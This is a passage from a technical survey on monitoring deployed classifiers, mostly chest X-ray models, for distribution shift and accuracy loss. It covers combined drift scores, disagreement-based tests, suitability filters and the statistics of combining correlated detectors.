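| Fewer rows with low values in single columns | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Fewer rows far from the average | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Overall accuracy | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.75 |

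The pair of tests had the best overall accuracy, 0.75 compared with 0.69 for the input test. Unlike the merged domain classifier, it kept most of the strengths of both parts. Adding predictions to the domain classifier barely helped it detect the missing part of the largest class and reduced detection of one type of subsampling from 70% to 17%. A drop that large is surprising, since a random forest can learn to ignore useless inputs, but it shows that giving a combiner more signals can make it worse.

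The pair's lead comes partly from its thresholds. A Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when tests overlap. With two classes, for example, the predicted probabilities add up to 1, so testing both is the same as testing one twice, but the correction still halves the threshold. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt therefore split the reference data at random 100 times, ran the test on each split, and set the threshold at the p-value that only 5% of the splits fell below. For the prediction test on two-class datasets, this raised the threshold from 0.025 to 0.089 on average. In the table, both combined methods use these adapted thresholds, while the single tests use ordinary ones. Adapting the thresholds also made the single prediction and input tests more sensitive on all ten types of shift, so the pair's lead would have been smaller if every method had used adapted thresholds.

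The accuracy figures also give little weight to false alarms. Each dataset contributed ten shifted cases and one unshifted case, so a detector that always raised an alarm would score about 0.91, higher than any method in the study.

Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt also proved that prediction tests can lose power as the monitored model gets worse. The classifier in the earlier example reports pneumonia in 80% of patients who have it and 10% of those who don't. If prevalence rises by 10 percentage points, the share of positive reports rises by 0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 7 points. If the classifier replaces half its answers with coin flips, those rates become 65% and 30%, and the same change in prevalence raises the share by only 3.5 points. Detecting a change half as large takes about four times as many images. A second test on the inputs is therefore most useful when the classifier is weak.

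### CheXstray and its weighted sum

Soin, Merkow and colleagues (2022), in *CheXstray*, combined many more signals into one drift score for a chest X-ray classifier. The signals fall into three groups:

- File metadata, such as the patient's age and sex, the view, the machine's manufacturer and the X-ray exposure.
- Image encodings from a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers from which it can approximately rebuild the image.
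- The classifier's predicted probabilities for ten labels.

The system compares each signal in the last 30 days of images with the same signal in a reference set, using the KS statistic for continuous values and a chi-square statistic for categories. Soin and colleagues used the statistics instead of the p-values because the p-values were noisy. Both statistics also depend on the number of images, so the system draws 2,500 exams with replacement from each window, computes the statistics, and averages them over 20 such draws. This makes windows of different sizes comparable, but repeating an exam adds no information about the patients.

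The combined score is called multi-modal concordance (MMC):

MMC = Σ α_i × (ψ_i − ζ_i) / η_i.

Here ψ_i is the statistic for signal i in the new window, and ζ_i and η_i are the mean and standard deviation of that statistic over windows from the reference period. The weight α_i depends on how closely the signal followed the classifier's AUROC in past windows:

α_i = |correlation between ψ_i and AUROC|.

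The signs are then reversed so that a lower MMC means more drift. Suppose two signals are both four standard deviations above their usual level, one with a weight of 0.8 and the other with a weight of 0.1. The first lowers MMC by 3.2 and the second by 0.4.

Soin and colleagues tested the score on a Spanish collection whose X-rays carry their original dates. They used 2013 as the reference year and 2014 as incoming data, and introduced three kinds of drift into the 2014 data. In the first, they replaced all exams from June onwards with hard cases, in which the classifier had given a low score to a disease that was present or a high score to one that was absent. The weighted score fell further as the cases got harder, while an unweighted average was nearly the same at each level of difficulty.

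In the second, they simulated a failed filter that let through side-view X-rays, although the classifier had trained only on frontal ones. AUROC fell from above 0.9 to about 0.85, and MMC fell to about −4. When only side views remained, AUROC fell to about 0.75 and MMC to about −8. In the third, they added X-rays of children, which came without metadata. MMC, computed from only the encodings and predictions, fell sharply, and by more than the loss in accuracy would suggest. Soin and colleagues consider the larger drop appropriate, since most such classifiers aren't approved for children.

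The weights assume that signals that tracked accuracy in the past will also track it in the next drift. If a hospital used the same manufacturer's machines throughout the reference year, the manufacturer field can't have correlated with accuracy, so it gets almost no weight when a new manufacturer's machine arrives. The correlations are also less certain than the number of windows suggests, because the windows overlap. Windows that start one day apart share 29 of their 30 days, and a year contains only about 12 non-overlapping windows.

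Another problem is that the choice of hard cases probably gives the prediction signals more weight. The reference year contained few periods of poor accuracy, so Soin and colleagues added hard cases to it before computing the weights. They selected these cases by the classifier's scores, so the distribution of scores changes along with accuracy. They selected the cases for the first experiment in the same way, which gave the weighted score an advantage there. The other two experiments are fairer tests, but side views and children are easy changes to detect.

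### A test on data from the pandemic

Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI*, tested a successor, MMC+, on real rather than simulated drift. They collected 90,581 chest X-ray studies from Massachusetts General Hospital between July 2019 and June 2021. They trained a classifier for nine findings on the first three months of data, used the next three months as the reference and monitored the rest, which included the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

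MMC+ replaces the test statistics with distances between distributions. For each signal, it measures the distance between the new window and a random subset of the reference set, then subtracts the distance between two random reference subsets of the same size. The second distance shows how much windows of that size differ by chance. Repeating this 20 times gives an uncertainty range, which widens when few images arrive. A pretrained medical image model supplies the encodings, so a hospital doesn't need to train its own.

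The successor, MMC+, relies less on past correlations. Metadata, image encodings and predictions each get a third of the weight, and correlation with AUROC determines only how the metadata's third is split among its fields. Higher MMC+ scores mean more drift.

Because the reference period contains no drift, Merkow and colleagues couldn't choose an alarm threshold by testing it on examples. They used Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often any variable with a variance of 1 can exceed its mean by a given amount, whatever the shape of its distribution. For a false alarm rate of at most p per window, the threshold is

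T = √((1 − p) / p).

With p = 0.01, the threshold is 9.95, which they rounded to 10. If the scores followed a normal distribution, a threshold of 2.33 would give a 1% false alarm rate. The higher threshold protects against false alarms when the distribution is unusual, but it makes the monitor less sensitive and slower to detect drift.

MMC+ raised no alarm before Massachusetts declared a state of emergency on 10 March 2020. Its first alarm came 27 days later, when almost all the images in the 30-day window were from after the declaration, and the score stayed high for the rest of the study. All three groups of signals rose together, so the pandemic doesn't show that combining them helped detect the drift. The change was also huge, with the share of X-rays from portable machines rising from 28% in the reference period to 51% afterwards.

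The separate signals were more useful for explaining what had happened, since the total score could not have revealed the cause. The classifier became much worse at recognising an enlarged heart. Over the same period, metadata showed that the share of X-rays taken from front to back rose from under 20% to over 40%. The heart looks larger in that view, which makes the condition harder to judge.

A high score also didn't necessarily mean that accuracy had fallen. Merkow and colleagues checked how often the AUROC for each finding stayed within three standard deviations of its reference level. The AUROC for an enlarged heart stayed in that range in 71% of windows with a score below 10 and 5% of windows with a higher score. For atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung), the share fell from 91% to 39%, but some of the AUROC changes were improvements. For edema, the share hardly changed, at 85% and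 81%. A low score didn't guarantee stable accuracy either, since the AUROC for an enlarged heart was outside the range in 29% of windows with a score below 10.

Two monitors based on p-values did worse on the same data, repeatedly crossing their alarm thresholds when no substantial shift had occurred. P-values shrink as windows grow, even if the change is no larger, whereas a distance measures only the size of the change.

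Monitoring the whole hospital with one score can also hide differences between departments. In the emergency room, MMC+ rose with the pandemic and stayed high. In an outpatient operating room, the uncertainty range widened and data stopped arriving for 50 days. Once data resumed, the score showed no lasting drift. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025) found that, in a simulation, separate monitors for each hospital had F1 scores 1.4% to 10.3% higher than one central monitor.

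Once a change has become permanent, an operator can choose a new reference period. When Merkow and colleagues switched the reference to data from the last three months of 2020, the score returned to its normal range. Changing the reference makes the monitor sensitive to further changes but does not repair the classifier, so someone needs to check the classifier's accuracy before accepting the new data as normal.

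### Identifying the type of shift

Roschewitz and colleagues kept their two signals separate and used the differences between them to identify the cause of a shift. Their detector, Duo, runs a KS test on each class's predicted probability and one test on image features, then applies a Bonferroni correction to all the p-values. The features come from a self-supervised encoder, a network trained on images without labels. Such encoders retain details that a disease classifier has learned to ignore. With 250 chest X-rays, tests on the encoder's features detected on average 85% of changes in the proportion of women, while tests on the classifier's outputs detected less than 5%.

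In tests on chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina, Duo detected more than 80% of shifts of nearly every type when given 1,000 images. Feature tests alone detected fewer than half of the prevalence shifts on average. Duo's false alarm rate was about 5% on most datasets and somewhat higher on mammograms.

If Duo raises an alarm, the method identifies the type of shift in four steps:

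1. Estimate the frequency of each disease in the new batch from the classifier's probabilities.
2. Resample the reference set so that it has the same frequencies.
3. Repeat the feature test. If it no longer finds a difference, attribute the alarm to prevalence shift.
4. If a difference remains, the images themselves have changed. Repeat the output test. If it found a difference before the resampling but finds none now, prevalence has changed as well. Otherwise, only the images have changed.

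For example, suppose pneumonia rises from 10% to 20% of patients and nothing else changes. Both tests may find a difference at first. Resampling the reference set so that 20% of its patients have pneumonia should remove both differences. If the hospital has also replaced its scanner, resampling may remove the output difference but not the feature difference.

The table shows how often the method identified the correct type, averaged over datasets and degrees of shift.

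| Shift | Images in the batch | Correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 500 | 85% |
| Prevalence | 1,000 | 95% |
| Scanner or image source | 500 (250 exams for mammograms) | 89% |
| Prevalence and images together | 1,000 | 85% |

The method identified all combined shifts in the retina photographs but only 75% of those that involved sex and prevalence in one chest X-ray collection. These figures come from repeatedly sampling existing datasets, so a new hospital could get different results.

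In the first step, a new scanner can distort the prevalence estimate, as it can in black-box shift detection. The method may then resample the reference set to match the false estimate and wrongly report that prevalence has changed too. The third step treats a non-significant result as evidence that the images are the same, but the batch may be too small to show a difference. Either error would lead the operator to correct for a change in prevalence that hasn't happened.

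The method also can't distinguish a new scanner from a new group of patients, since both change the images. Roschewitz and colleagues suggest adding metadata, as CheXstray does, to tell the two apart. Metadata could not replace the other signals, because it does not reveal a change in prevalence.

### Monitoring in hospitals since 2025

Reports from working hospitals mostly describe separate signals that staff read side by side. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 imaging algorithms, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. Every week, staff check how often each algorithm runs, how often it fails, and whether patient and scanner data have drifted. The system raises an alert when it finds a new category, such as an unknown scanner model, or a value outside the range seen before.

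Some of the most useful signals there were simple, such as the weekly run counts of two algorithms falling to zero. In one case, someone had changed the description attached to a type of MRI scan, so the software no longer sent those scans to the algorithm. A drift score computed from incoming images may miss this problem, because there are no images to compare. CheXstray, for example, skips any window with fewer than 150 exams.

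Cook and colleagues also used metadata to find out why an algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck kept crashing. Many of the failures involved a new type of CT scanner, but the cause was the large images and thin slices that these scanners often produced. They stopped sending such images to the algorithm while developing a new version. Without the algorithm's output, specialists took a median of 44 minutes per case instead of 19.

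*A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a live system at Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health provider, that monitors the inputs of a model predicting hospital admissions. In mid-2023, the system detected a real shift in the results of one blood test, and monitoring that input alone was enough to find it. According to the paper, a similar shift in a more important input could have affected the final risk scores.

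Unlike the other systems, the British monitoring service of Luis and colleagues also tracks how often human readers accept the AI's findings. In a test on past X-rays, readers' agreement with the AI at one of the two hospital trusts rose over ten reading sessions, from about 70% at the start to over 80% by the fitted trend. Without correct answers to compare against, the rise could mean either that readers had learned when to trust the AI or that they had stopped checking it. No individual reader's results crossed the alarm limit.

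The service also flagged 78 of 898 X-rays at the other trust as unusual, mostly because of poor positioning, medical devices or image artefacts. The method sets its threshold near the 90th percentile of the same images, so it will flag almost a tenth of them even if nothing has changed, and the number flagged is not evidence of drift. Charts of the AI's outputs raised four alarms across the two products, but Luis and colleagues did not correct for the number of charts, so some of the alarms may be due to chance.

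They could not repeat these analyses at the first trust because the platform had deleted its raw data after 30 days. Combining signals over time requires a record of all of them. The hospital platform described in *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) logs the input, output, time and model version of every prediction so that staff can monitor input drift and changes in accuracy.

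## Telling a drop in accuracy from a harmless change

A shift alarm means the data has changed, but a hospital also needs to know whether the monitored model now makes more mistakes. A new white border on every X-ray would set off a domain classifier, even if the model crops the border off and is as accurate as before.

A harmful change can be hard to detect. Suppose a classifier gets every X-ray wrong in which a tube covers part of the lung, and gets all others right. If the share of these images rises from 10% to 20%, accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, but the distribution of any signal shifts by at most 0.1. A KS test with 100 new and 2,000 reference images needs a gap of about 0.14, so it will usually miss the change.

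As long as the right answer for each input stays the same,

drop in accuracy = share of new inputs the classifier gets wrong − share of reference inputs it gets wrong.

A change in the data that doesn't lower the model's accuracy is harmless, but most shift detectors react to it anyway. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) points out that tests on individual input columns don't take the model's performance into account.

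Both kinds of mismatch occur in real data. *When to Trust a PFN* reports that accuracy on an income-prediction dataset rose by 9.4 percentage points after a shift, yet 12 of 15 detectors raised an alarm in practically every trial. The same paper reports that accuracy fell by 12.4 points on CIFAR-10.1, a set of photographs that researchers collected to imitate CIFAR-10. But in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022), five standard shift tests given 50 of these photographs detected the change in only 4% to 12% of trials, at a false alarm rate of 5%.

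### Estimating accuracy without correct answers

A more direct approach is to estimate accuracy on the new data. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes several ways to do this. Importance weighting gives more weight to reference cases that resemble the new data. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of X-rays from fixed machines and 70% of those from portable ones. If 20% of the reference images are portable, its accuracy on the reference set is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90. If half the new images are portable, its estimated accuracy on them is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.825. This assumes that the classifier's accuracy on each type of image has not changed.

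Another method estimates accuracy as the average confidence, which works only if the confidence is calibrated on the new data. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) found that this method's errors depended on how far the mix of predicted classes had shifted. An alternative that used the class frequencies of the training data as a fixed reference was more stable, with most errors below 0.1. Its estimates would probably be misleading if the true class frequencies had changed.

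### The suitability filter

Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, combined several output signals to decide whether accuracy has fallen too far. Their method has four steps:

1. Compute 12 signals from the classifier's logits and probabilities, such as the maximum softmax probability, the energy, and the gap between the two largest logits.
2. Fit a logistic regression on labelled data to estimate the probability that each answer is right, as in stacking.
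3. Average these probabilities over a separate test set and over the user's unlabelled data, which gives two estimates of accuracy.
4. Test whether the estimate for the user's data is lower by no more than a chosen margin m.

The last step is a non-inferiority test, a method that medical researchers use to check that a new treatment is not much worse than an old one. Most drift tests assume that nothing has changed until the data indicates otherwise, so a small batch tends to pass. A non-inferiority test assumes an unacceptable drop, so a small batch tends to fail. The filter returns "suitable" if it can reject that assumption and "inconclusive" if it can't. Its test statistic is

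t = (μ_new + m − μ_test) / √(s²_new / n_new + s²_test / n_test),

where μ is the average estimated probability, s its standard deviation and n the number of inputs.

Suppose estimated accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.88 and the margin is 0.05. With 1,000 inputs in each set and standard deviations of 0.2, t is 3.4 and the p-value is about 0.0004, so the filter returns "suitable". With only 100 new inputs, the p-value is about 0.08 and the result is inconclusive.

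### Results on real shifts

Pouget and colleagues tested the filter on three collections from WILDS, a benchmark of real distribution shifts: satellite images of buildings and land use, microscope images of cells, and online comments that may be toxic. They divided the data into groups, for example by year and region, and treated each group in turn as the user's data. They set the margin to zero, so "suitable" was the right decision only if accuracy had not fallen at all.

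On satellite images from later years, the filter made the right decision in 91.9% of trials and wrongly approved 1.8% of the cases in which accuracy had fallen. However, accuracy had fallen in nearly three-quarters of these trials, so a filter that never approved anything would have been right nearly three-quarters of the time. On cell images from new experiments, the filter was right in 97.5% of trials. Most of these comparisons were easy because the classifier's accuracy ranged from about 2% to 40% between groups of images.

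In about 8,400 of nearly 29,000 trials with satellite images, accuracy had fallen by more than 3 percentage points, and the filter approved none of them. The trials are not independent, since they reuse 46 groups of images and three trained classifiers in different combinations. The filter also did not approve some trials in which accuracy had risen. It approved all cases only when the rise was more than 6 points.

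The researchers also ran the filter with one signal at a time. The table gives results for satellite images from later years.

| Signals used | Right decisions | Failures wrongly approved | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 91.9% | 1.8% | 0.965 |
| Energy | 91.9% | 0.8% | 0.971 |
| Largest logit | 91.9% | 0.8% | 0.971 |
| Gap between two largest logits | 88.9% | 0.5% | 0.976 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.4% | 1.1% | 0.948 |
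| Average logit | 61.7% | 44.6% | 0.845 |
| Standard deviation of logits | 28.3% | 81.2% | 0.324 |

Energy alone did as well as all 12 signals together, which is unsurprising because every signal is a function of the same logits. Combining them mainly protected against choosing a bad signal, such as the standard deviation of the logits, which missed most failures. Neural networks and random forests, which can combine signals more flexibly, predicted correct answers no better than logistic regression.

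### How an overconfident estimate hides a failure

The filter compares estimates of accuracy, so it can be wrong when the estimates are. In the example above, estimated accuracy fell from 0.90 to 0.88, which is within the margin of 0.05. Suppose the estimate is correct on the test data but 0.08 too high on the new data. True accuracy then fell from 0.90 to 0.80, which is twice the margin. Collecting more unlabelled data makes this worse because it reduces the standard error around the wrong estimate, so the filter is more likely to treat the change as harmless.

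The WILDS results don't rule out this problem. On the satellite images, Pouget and colleagues found that the estimates were often too high on the user's data, and that this error grew as true accuracy fell. The error grew more slowly than accuracy fell, so the estimates still usually dropped when accuracy did, which is enough for the right decision when the margin is zero. In the example, a margin of zero would also have prevented approval, since 0.88 is below 0.90. With a positive margin, the size of the estimated drop matters too. At a margin of 0.05, they found that poor calibration on the new data led to more wrong approvals.

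Their remedy is to label a small sample of the user's data from time to time, measure the error of the estimates, and adjust the margin:

m′ = m + Δ_test − Δ_new,

where Δ is estimated accuracy minus true accuracy. In the example, m′ = 0.05 + 0 − 0.08 = −0.03. The estimate for the new data must now exceed 0.93, so 0.88 no longer passes.

The adjustment's reliability depends on the labelled sample. With 100 labelled images and a true accuracy of 0.80, the standard error of Δ_new is up to about 0.04, half the size of the error it is meant to correct. The same 100 labels would give a direct estimate of accuracy that is about as precise. The adjustment is therefore most useful for later, unlabelled batches, if the error stays similar in them. Pouget and colleagues did not apply it in their main experiments, because labelled user data may be unavailable or unrepresentative.

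### Why calibration needs an assumption

No estimator can guarantee calibration on arbitrary new data. Suppose a hospital receives 1,000 X-rays, of which 200 look unlike anything in the reference set, and the classifier is right on 720 of the other 800. Its accuracy is 0.92 if it is also right on all 200 unfamiliar images, and 0.72 if it is wrong on all of them. As with a pure concept shift, every signal is identical in both cases, so the estimate must be the same. An estimate of 0.82 is off by 0.10 either way, and any other estimate is further off in one of the two cases.

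*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes this argument formally. More unlabelled data describes the inputs more precisely but can't show which set of answers is correct. Guarantees remain possible under assumptions that link the old data to the new, such as pure prevalence shift or a limit on how much more common any kind of case can become. Similarly, *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that a standard limit on the error after a shift includes a term for how well one classifier could fit both the old and the new answers. Estimating that term generally requires new answers.

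It is sometimes reasonable to assume, as Pouget and colleagues suggest, that the new data consists of subgroups already present in the old data. An operator can then calibrate the estimates within each subgroup, so they stay accurate if the new hospital has, say, more elderly patients. This would not help with images from a scanner that produced none of the reference images.

### Tests based on disagreement

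Another approach is to check whether the training data determines the answers on the new inputs. Detectron, a method by Ginsberg and colleagues, trains new classifiers to stay correct on the training data while disagreeing with the original classifier on the new data. These classifiers can disagree more when the new images are unfamiliar, because they can't change their answers on familiar ones without making mistakes on the training images.

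For an image that the original classifier assigned to class y, out of C classes, the new classifier minimises

−(1 / (C − 1)) Σ log p_c, summed over every class c except y.

This term rewards the classifier for giving probability to any class but y. Ginsberg and colleagues weight it by 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of new images. With 20 images, disagreeing on all of them counts for 20/21, slightly less than one right answer on the training data. They train up to five classifiers in turn, each on the images for which no earlier one has disagreed. To set the alarm threshold, they repeat the procedure on 100 random samples of unseen reference data. Another version tests the entropy of the classifiers' average prediction instead of counting disagreements.

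The method requires the training data and new training for every batch. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) removes both requirements with a method called D3M, which learns a probability distribution over the classifier's logits instead of a single set. D3M draws many alternative predictions from this distribution and records the highest rate of disagreement with the classifier's usual predictions. It raises an alarm when that rate is unusually high.

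The table shows how often several methods detected three harmful shifts: the CIFAR-10.1 photographs, tissue images from a new hospital, and heart disease records from other hospitals.

| Method | Photographs, 10 / 50 | Tissue images, 10 / 50 | Heart records, 10 / 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on class probabilities | 0.07 / 0.12 | 0.16 / 0.87 | 0.13 / 0.46 |
| Domain classifier | 0.03 / 0.04 | 0.11 / 0.59 | 0.15 / 0.98 |
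| Detectron, disagreement | 0.37 / 0.83 | 0.97 / 0.96 | 0.24 / 0.82 |
| Detectron, entropy | 0.35 / 0.92 | 0.97 / 1.00 | 0.45 / 1.00 |
| D3M | 0.40 / 0.74 | 0.89 / 0.99 | 0.38 / 0.69 |

In most cases, both disagreement methods needed far fewer samples than the other tests. D3M had an advantage in this comparison because its false alarm limit was 10% and the others' was 5%. Its results also varied widely between runs. With 20 heart records, its detection rate averaged 0.25 and had a standard deviation of 0.28.

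All three shifts were harmful, so the table can't show whether these methods ignore harmless ones. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on hospital records. They trained a model to predict deaths within 14 days using data from before 2018, then monitored it in six-month periods. Its performance barely changed, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on data with increasing shares of patients of other ages, performance fell and D3M detected the change.

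The theoretical case for treating disagreement as a sign of failure is weaker. Nguyen and colleagues prove that disagreement implies lower accuracy if the disagreement rate rises by at least 2(κ + ε), where κ is a limit on the size of the shift and ε is the classifier's original error rate. But a shift within that limit can't change the disagreement rate by more than κ. If κ is 0.1, for example, the rate can rise by at most 0.1, while the condition requires a rise of at least 0.2. No real shift can meet the condition, so the evidence that disagreement signals a drop in accuracy comes from experiments.

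Disagreement can also provide an upper limit on the error rate. *ODD* (2025) explains a bound that Rosenfeld and Garg published in 2023:

error on new data ≤ error on old data + (disagreement on new data − disagreement on old data).

If a classifier has an error rate of 0.10 on old images, and a second model disagrees with it on 4% of old images and 15% of new ones, the upper limit on its error rate for new images is 0.10 + (0.15 − 0.04) = 0.21, plus an allowance for sampling error. The bound assumes that disagreement with the second model rises at least as much as the classifier's error rate does, so it depends on how the second model is trained. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) shows that the usual training objectives may not find the largest disagreement even with unlimited data. A corrected objective improved Detectron on heart disease records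 with five levels of severity. With only two classes, it is equivalent to the old one.

### Disagreement and confidence in 2026

*When to Trust a PFN* (November 2026) adapts the idea to tabular foundation models, which read a table of labelled examples and classify new rows without further training. Its method, CALD, briefly retrains the model's last layers to give right answers on a small labelled set while changing its answers on the new batch. These goals conflict when the batch is familiar, which keeps the loss on the labelled set high. The conflict is weaker when the batch is unfamiliar and the loss falls further, so CALD raises an alarm when the loss is unusually low.

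The study compared CALD with 15 other detectors on seven harmful and seven harmless shifts, counting a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than about 4.8 points. With the better of two foundation models, CALD detected harmful shifts in 95% of trials on average and raised no alarm in 57% of trials with harmless ones. Maximum softmax probability, a much simpler signal, achieved 95% and 45%, so CALD's gain was modest. For these figures, the researchers chose CALD's learning rate for each dataset using known shifted data, which an operator would not have.

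They then added a second signal, the drop in the model's average confidence, and raised an alarm only if both signals did. This experiment used the weaker foundation model, a fixed learning rate and 15 datasets.

| Rule | Alarms on harmful shifts | Silence on harmless shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CALD alone | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Confidence drop alone | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| Alarm only if both agree | 0.77 | 0.83 |

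Compared with CALD alone, the combination avoided many false alarms and missed few additional failures. Compared with the confidence drop alone, it was a poor tradeoff because the false alarm rate fell by 7 percentage points while the detection rate fell by 20. On the heart disease records, the confidence drop detected the shift in 98% of trials and the combination in 29%, because CALD usually raised no alarm. However, the confidence drop would miss a failure in an overconfident model whose confidence stayed high.

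The study also changed the right answers without changing the inputs, and accuracy fell by 52 to 98 points. On nine of ten datasets, CALD's AUROC stayed within 0.03 of its value without the shift. It rose on the tenth only because the sampling had slightly altered the inputs.

### Adding a few correct answers

A small, steady supply of correct answers removes the need to trust a model's calibration. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes a monitor by Amoukou and colleagues (2024) that tracks errors predicted by a trained estimator. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, object that such monitors can limit false alarms only under calibration assumptions that are hard to check. In their own method, a second model supplies provisional labels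 for the unlabelled data, and a few true labels correct the result:

estimated error = provisional error on unlabelled data + (true error − provisional error on labelled data).

Suppose the provisional labels give an error rate of 12% on the unlabelled data and 13% on the labelled data, but the true rate on the labelled data is 20%. The provisional labels underestimate the labelled error rate by 7 percentage points, so the corrected estimate for the unlabelled data is 12% + 7% = 19%. This estimate is right on average no matter how poor the second model is, but a poor model makes it noisier and delays the alarm.

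Zhang and colleagues tested this on photographs with gradually increasing noise, using one labelled and 15 unlabelled images at each step. They allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm over the whole run. The classifier's average error passed the limit at step 600. Their method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with about step 800 for a monitor that used only the labelled images. A monitor that used only the unlabelled images never raised an alarm. Most of the benefit came from the labels, and adding the unlabelled images brought the alarm forward by about 40 steps.

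## How correlated detectors and averaging hide errors

Averaging several signals reduces random variation, but it works well only if the signals vary independently. If dark X-rays raise all the signals at once, for example, the average is nearly as noisy as a single signal.

### What correlation does to an average

Take k signals, each standardised to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on normal inputs, and let ρ be the average correlation between pairs. The variance of the signals' average is

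(1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k.

The formula gives 0.2 for five independent signals and 0.6 for five signals with a correlation ρ of 0.5. Adding more signals with the same correlation can never bring it below 0.5. The inverse of the formula, k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), is the effective number of signals, meaning how many independent ones would give an equally steady average. At a correlation of 0.5, five signals are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to just under 2.

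Suppose a failure raises every signal by one standard deviation. If the signals follow bell curves, one signal alone has an AUROC of 0.76. The average of five independent signals reaches 0.94. If each pair of signals has a correlation of 0.5, the average reaches only 0.82, and adding more equally correlated signals can't raise it above 0.84.

An operator who ignores this correlation when setting a threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate also gets a rate of about 17% on normal inputs. A correction like Brown's can prevent this excess.

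Correlation can help a combiner that subtracts signals instead of adding them. Suppose two feature distances have a correlation of 0.9 because both rise on dark images, and a failure raises only the first by one standard deviation. Subtracting one distance from the other mostly cancels the effect of darkness, so the failure shifts the difference by 2.2 of its own standard deviations. To benefit from this, the operator has to know which signal will react, or use a measure such as the Mahalanobis distance, which is sensitive to departures in any direction.

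### Average or maximum

The table shows p-values for two images that five standardised detectors have scored. The figures for the maximum include the Bonferroni correction.

| Scores | Average, independent detectors | Average, correlation 0.5 | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.037 | 0.15 | 0.00016 |
| 1.2, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2 | 0.0037 | 0.061 | 0.58 |

Only about 1 normal input in 30,000 scores 4 or more on a given detector, but an image that scores 4 on one detector and 0 on the other four averages just 0.8. A second image scores 1.2 on all five detectors. Its maximum is unremarkable, since about 12% of normal inputs score above 1.2 on any one detector. Five independent detectors rarely all score that high together, so the second image's average is unusual enough to raise an alarm at the 5% level. If the detectors are correlated, they score high together more often by chance,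 and the same average no longer raises an alarm.

So averaging works better when weak evidence is spread over many signals, and taking the maximum works better when one signal carries strong evidence. *Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2010) proves a version of this rule. If one of 10,000 signals has changed, a test on the sum of squares needs a change of around 10 standard deviations to detect it, while a test on the maximum needs about 4.3. The sum of squares is close to the best possible test when at least about 100 of the 10,000 signals have changed, and the maximum is when at most about 10 have. Between the two, the paper recommends higher criticism, which compares the number of signals above each possible threshold with the number expected by chance. These results are for very large numbers of signals, so they are only a rough guide for five detectors.

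An operator who doesn't know which kind of failure to expect can compute both p-values and double the smaller one to correct for running two tests. If the detectors are independent, this gives 0.0003 for the first image and 0.007 for the second.

If any detector can raise the alarm without a correction, five independent detectors with false alarm rates of 5% will together flag 1 − 0.95⁵ = 23% of normal inputs. Bringing this down to 5% requires lowering each detector's rate to about 1%, which makes each one miss more failures. If the detectors have a correlation of 0.5, the uncorrected rate is about 17%, so the usual correction is stricter than necessary. In the simulations in *Truncated Cauchy Combination Test* (2025), Tippett's rule had a false alarm rate of 5.0% and a detection rate of 100% with independent tests, but these fell to 2.7% and 75% with a correlation of 0.6. Ranking a second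 time on calibration inputs avoids this loss.

Aggarwal (2013), in *Outlier Ensembles*, defended the maximum, arguing that the correction is the same for every input and so doesn't change their order. He warned that detectors unrelated to the failure can drastically dilute an average. He is right about the correction, but unrelated detectors add noise to the maximum too. If a failure raises one of five independent signals by two standard deviations, that signal alone has an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.82 for the maximum of all five and 0.74 for their average.

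### Programs that fail together

The correlations so far describe normal inputs, but how many failures go undetected depends on whether the detectors miss the same ones. Suppose two detectors each miss 20% of failures. If their misses are independent, both miss 4% of failures. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 12%. Detectors that read the same activations are likely to miss the same failures, since none of them can detect a difference that the network has already discarded.

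Software engineers met the problem decades ago in N-version programming, where several people write the same program independently and the computer takes a vote among the results. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the best-known test of the idea. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They ran every program on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a trusted version.

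The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases. The test statistic implies that independent failures would have produced only about 126 such cases. In two of the 1,255 cases, eight programs failed at once.

Their counts can also be used to estimate how much voting would have helped. An average program failed in about 700 of the million cases. In an average group of three, at least two programs failed together in about 37 cases, compared with about 1 if failures had been independent. Voting would have helped a lot, but much less than the theory predicted. The six programs that never failed would have done better than the vote, but nobody could have identified them in advance.

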